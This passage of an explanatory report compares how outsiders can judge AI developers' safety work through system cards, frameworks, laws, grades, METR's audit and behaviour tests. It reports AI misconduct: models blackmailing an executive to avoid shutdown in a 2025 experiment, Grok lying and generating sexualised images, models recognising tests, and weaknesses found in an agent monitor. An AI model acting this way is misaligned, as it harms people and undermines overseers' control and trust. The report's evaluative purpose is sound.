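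Papers also appear long after a company decides how much research to pay for. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded Superalignment and lost many of its safety researchers, yet its count rose to 12 papers from two in 2023, which would make 2024 look like its best year for safety. Other teams were still publishing, and some of the papers may have reported work that began before the departures.

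## Judging safety from disclosures, grades, audits and tests

Outsiders can't see how much a developer spends on safety, so they usually judge the developer by what it publishes, how reviewers grade it, what auditors find and how its models behave in tests. A company can write an impressive document in a few weeks, but it has much less control over the result of a test that somebody else designed and ran.

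### System cards and safety frameworks

A typical system card describes a model's training in general terms, then reports tests for dangerous capabilities, refusals, honesty and conduct as an agent. Cards show which dangers the developer looks for, and some include unflattering results. xAI's cards, for example, report that Grok's lying rate nearly tripled. But the developer chooses the tests and settings, and nobody else can rerun tests that use private questions or unreleased versions of a model. Cards are also a poor guide to how much work went into testing, because a test that took ten people six months and a ready-made one that an engineer downloaded each fill one row of a table.

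A safety framework is a promise about future conduct, so the parts worth looking for are numerical thresholds and the consequences of missing them. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds for release. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure.

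Both standards are loose. If a model answers 5% of restricted questions at random, someone who asks 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Refusals aren't really random, so the true chance could be higher or lower. The honesty standard is even weaker. Grok 4.1, released six weeks before this version of the framework, met that standard despite lying in 49% of cases on MASK by xAI's own measurement.

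Much of the remaining wording requires little of xAI. The company "may publish" its benchmark results, reviews of its compliance with the framework, figures on how much of its code its models write, and surveys of its staff. It may also redact them. xAI says it already monitors Grok's public activity on X and responds rapidly to risks. It wrote this on 30 December 2025, around the time people were using Grok on X to digitally undress strangers.

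In the framework, xAI also comes close to claiming that models become safe without safety research. It refers to "incidental alignment resulting from post-training" and reports that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without safety-specific training data. xAI attributes this to ordinary training, not to compute as such, and doesn't rely on it, since the company also trains models to refuse and runs filters. It also cites the MASK finding that larger models may be more accurate without being more honest.

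### What the law adds

xAI wrote its framework to comply with a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. Since January 2026, the law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, to publish a report with each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. SpaceX's AI business took in that much about every 17 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

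SB 53 makes a developer's safety framework somewhat better evidence of safety, because California can fine a developer that breaks its own rules or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. But it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will", because it is easier to catch a developer breaking strict, specific rules.

The law covers a narrow set of dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve an AI giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The millions of sexualised images that Grok generated fall outside that definition.

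The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, and in many cases bring in outside evaluators. Officials can therefore see material that the public can't. xAI signed the safety chapter but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, and Meta refused to sign any part of the code.

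Neither set of rules requires a minimum amount of safety research or makes a developer publish the share of its resources that goes to safety, so a company could comply with both and still spend very little on alignment.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute turns this kind of evidence into grades twice a year. For its Summer 2026 index, published in July, seven volunteer experts in AI and its governance assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used papers, model cards, news reports and a company survey, with a cut-off of 3 June. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A equals 4.0, a C equals 2.0 and an F equals 0.

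| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Average of the other five areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | 2.40 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B− | 1.98 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B− | 1.80 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | 1.00 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D− | 0.88 | D | 0.48 |
| Alibaba | D− | 0.87 | D | 0.62 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | 0.14 |
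| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D− | 0.00 |

The index may reward companies for publishing things. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, more than in any other area. The last column of the table tests this with a simple average of the letter grades in the other five areas. Every company's score falls, but the order barely changes, and Anthropic stays about two points ahead of xAI. This is only a partial test, because the reviewers also relied heavily on documents to grade frameworks and risk assessments, so a company that did excellent work but didn't disclose it would still get a bad grade.

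Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators. The Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether all seven put xAI near 0.65 or disagreed sharply. The difference of a hundredth of a point between Zhipu and Alibaba is meaningless, but a gap of two points would probably remain with a different panel.

The institute's campaigning and its reviewers' criticism of the industry probably affect how high the grades are more than how the companies rank. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, meaning its plans for keeping very powerful AI under control, and a reviewer who thinks nobody has an adequate plan will mark everyone down. But a company's lobbying can also affect its grade, and therefore the ranking. The institute says OpenAI and Google DeepMind would raise their scores by, among other steps, bringing their public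 policy positions into line with their safety commitments.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer editions. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and no tests of whether its models could automate AI research. They also objected that nothing in its framework connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. xAI does call its two thresholds criteria for deployment, but it sets out no procedure for applying them. The F is also out of date in one respect, since the evidence stops before Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and the new safeguards that came with the last of them. Moonshot, whose model ranked above xAI's in July, isn't in the index at all.

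FAR.AI's security leaderboard is a useful comparison because it doesn't rely on documents. Both the index and the leaderboard rate xAI as weak and Anthropic and OpenAI as strong, but Google is close behind OpenAI in the index and close to xAI on the leaderboard. The leaderboard covers only resistance to misuse, so Google could deserve its C in the index for other work. But a buyer who took that C to measure how well Gemini resists jailbreaks would be badly misled.

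### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An evaluator with access to internal records can learn what a developer would not put in a system card. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed recent example. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing the research.

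According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that the models' capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index showed a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered this to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

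*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A leading developer therefore seems to have doubled its pace without growing its training compute any faster. Its compute was still growing quickly, though, and AI systems that do research also need chips.

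Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in methods, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. It said these confidential details could speed up its competitors. That reason is believable, because rivals would study such figures, but readers now have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. They can at least learn that evidence is missing, because METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it.

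Even with the redactions, the access showed that Anthropic's public and private views differed. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company's central estimate was just below two, and that it thought exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have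 been crossed.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This doesn't show that safety's share was low. The line between safety and capability work is hard to draw, and eleven weeks is a short time to draw it. But even the developer with the best grade for openness has not let an outsider confirm the figure.

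METR's independence has limits too. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it used free access to the company's models. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Even so, in May METR (2026) published its view that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey in the report was weak evidence.

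A determined developer could still mislead an evaluator. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR cautioned that its methods wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game them. Brinsa notes that in the 2026 assessment, METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to use the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data.

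Four developers, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, have opened their internal models to METR for testing, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR could also read what those models wrote as they reasoned, and look at private evidence on whether AI agents could do harm inside each company. The companies approved which private evidence METR could publish. xAI isn't on the list, but it may have refused or METR may not have asked. Taking part can also bring bad publicity that a developer avoids by keeping evaluators out. In a separate three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own agents.

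xAI does give the US government access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it agreed in May to testing before release, along with Google and Microsoft. But the public may learn little from government vetting. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the voluntary framework it was drawing up for vetting frontier models.

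### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
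2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. It originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in early December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December. By the end of January, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

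Musk has defended having no separate safety department at xAI, but the company has now agreed to a requirement to form an internal team to monitor safety. If it does, outsiders can ask who leads the team and whether it can delay a release. xAI could meet the deadline by reassigning a few engineers, but that would change little.

Gan points out that the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Unless a company volunteers them, the public will learn that it has hired an auditor but not what the auditor found. The auditors may also vary in quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor calls for rules so that careful firms don't lose work to careless ones. Both writers work in auditing and would benefit from a bigger market for accredited audits. Their concern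 is still reasonable, because a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

An audit of this kind would examine whether controls work, not whether a developer does enough research. A small company with good engineers could pass by installing well-known safeguards and monitoring them properly.

### The same scenarios for every model

A model's behaviour is harder to make look good than a document, particularly when one organisation runs the same test on several developers' models. The table shows FAR.AI's July 2026 results alongside an older alignment experiment. In that experiment, from 2025, Anthropic had models handle email at a fictional company, where they discovered that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Anthropic counted how often each model resorted to blackmail.

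| Developer | Blackmail rate, 2025 | Cost of a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 96% (Claude Opus 4) | None found; estimated above $14,000 (Claude Fable 5) |
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-4.1) | None found; estimated above $14,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google | 96% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Under $300 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 80% (Grok 3 Beta) | $58 (Grok 4.5) |

The jailbreak results roughly follow what is known about investment, except for Google's. The blackmail results don't follow it at all, since Anthropic's Claude did as badly as any model and Grok did no worse than GPT. One contrived scenario isn't enough to rank developers, and all four have since replaced those models. But if large alignment teams had reliably prevented this kind of misconduct by 2025, Claude should have done better than Grok.

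The result of a safety test can depend on who designs it. xAI's and FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5's cybersecurity safeguards, for example, gave opposite results. Developers can also train on scenarios that resemble a well-known test, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

Even an honest pass is weak evidence of investment. A developer may have copied published methods, or trained its model on the outputs of a better-behaved one. Its model may also be too weak to do the harmful thing. Suppose half of all developers invest heavily in safety, and 90% of their models pass a certain test. If 60% of the other developers' models pass too, the chance that a developer whose model passes has invested heavily is

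(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

That is only slightly better than the 50% estimate before the test. A fail is more informative here, because it lowers the chance to 20%. On a harder test that only 20% of the other developers' models passed, a pass would raise the chance to 82%. Tests that almost every model passes are therefore of little use for identifying which developers have done the work.

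Heavy investment in safety research is evidence that a developer is trying to make its models safe, but only the models' behavior can show whether it is succeeding. The research may fail, address the wrong fault, or produce a method that managers don't use because it would delay a release. A developer may also spend more because its models are more capable and therefore more dangerous. Anthropic had one of the largest safety teams in the industry when Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test.

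The different signals are most useful together, since a developer that games one of them may find it hard to game the rest.

| Signal | What it shows | How a developer can game it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff and papers | That people work on safety, and some of what they study | Relabel product staff; split one result into several papers | Anyone can count papers; only the developer knows its staff |
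| Pledge of compute | What the developer was willing to promise | Leave the total and the timing vague | Only the developer, unless it lets an evaluator see its records |
| System card | Which dangers the developer tests for | Choose flattering tests and settings | Anyone can rerun the public tests after release |
| Safety framework | What the developer says would stop a release | Set loose thresholds; write "may" instead of "will" | Regulators in California and the EU, in part |
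| Future of Life Institute index | How published evidence looks to expert critics | Publish more without doing more | Anyone can read the evidence, but not the individual grades |
| Assessment by METR | Whether internal data match public statements | Redact evidence, refuse requests or narrow the scope | METR and the developer |
| Audit under the White House Accord | Whether the developer's controls work | Hire a lenient auditor; keep the results private | The auditor and the board committee |
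| Cost of a jailbreak | How well safeguards resist a skilled attacker | Block only the attacks that testers are known to use | Any skilled team that can use the model |
| Same-scenario behaviour test | How models act in those particular situations | Train on similar scenarios | Anyone with access to the models, if the scenarios are public |
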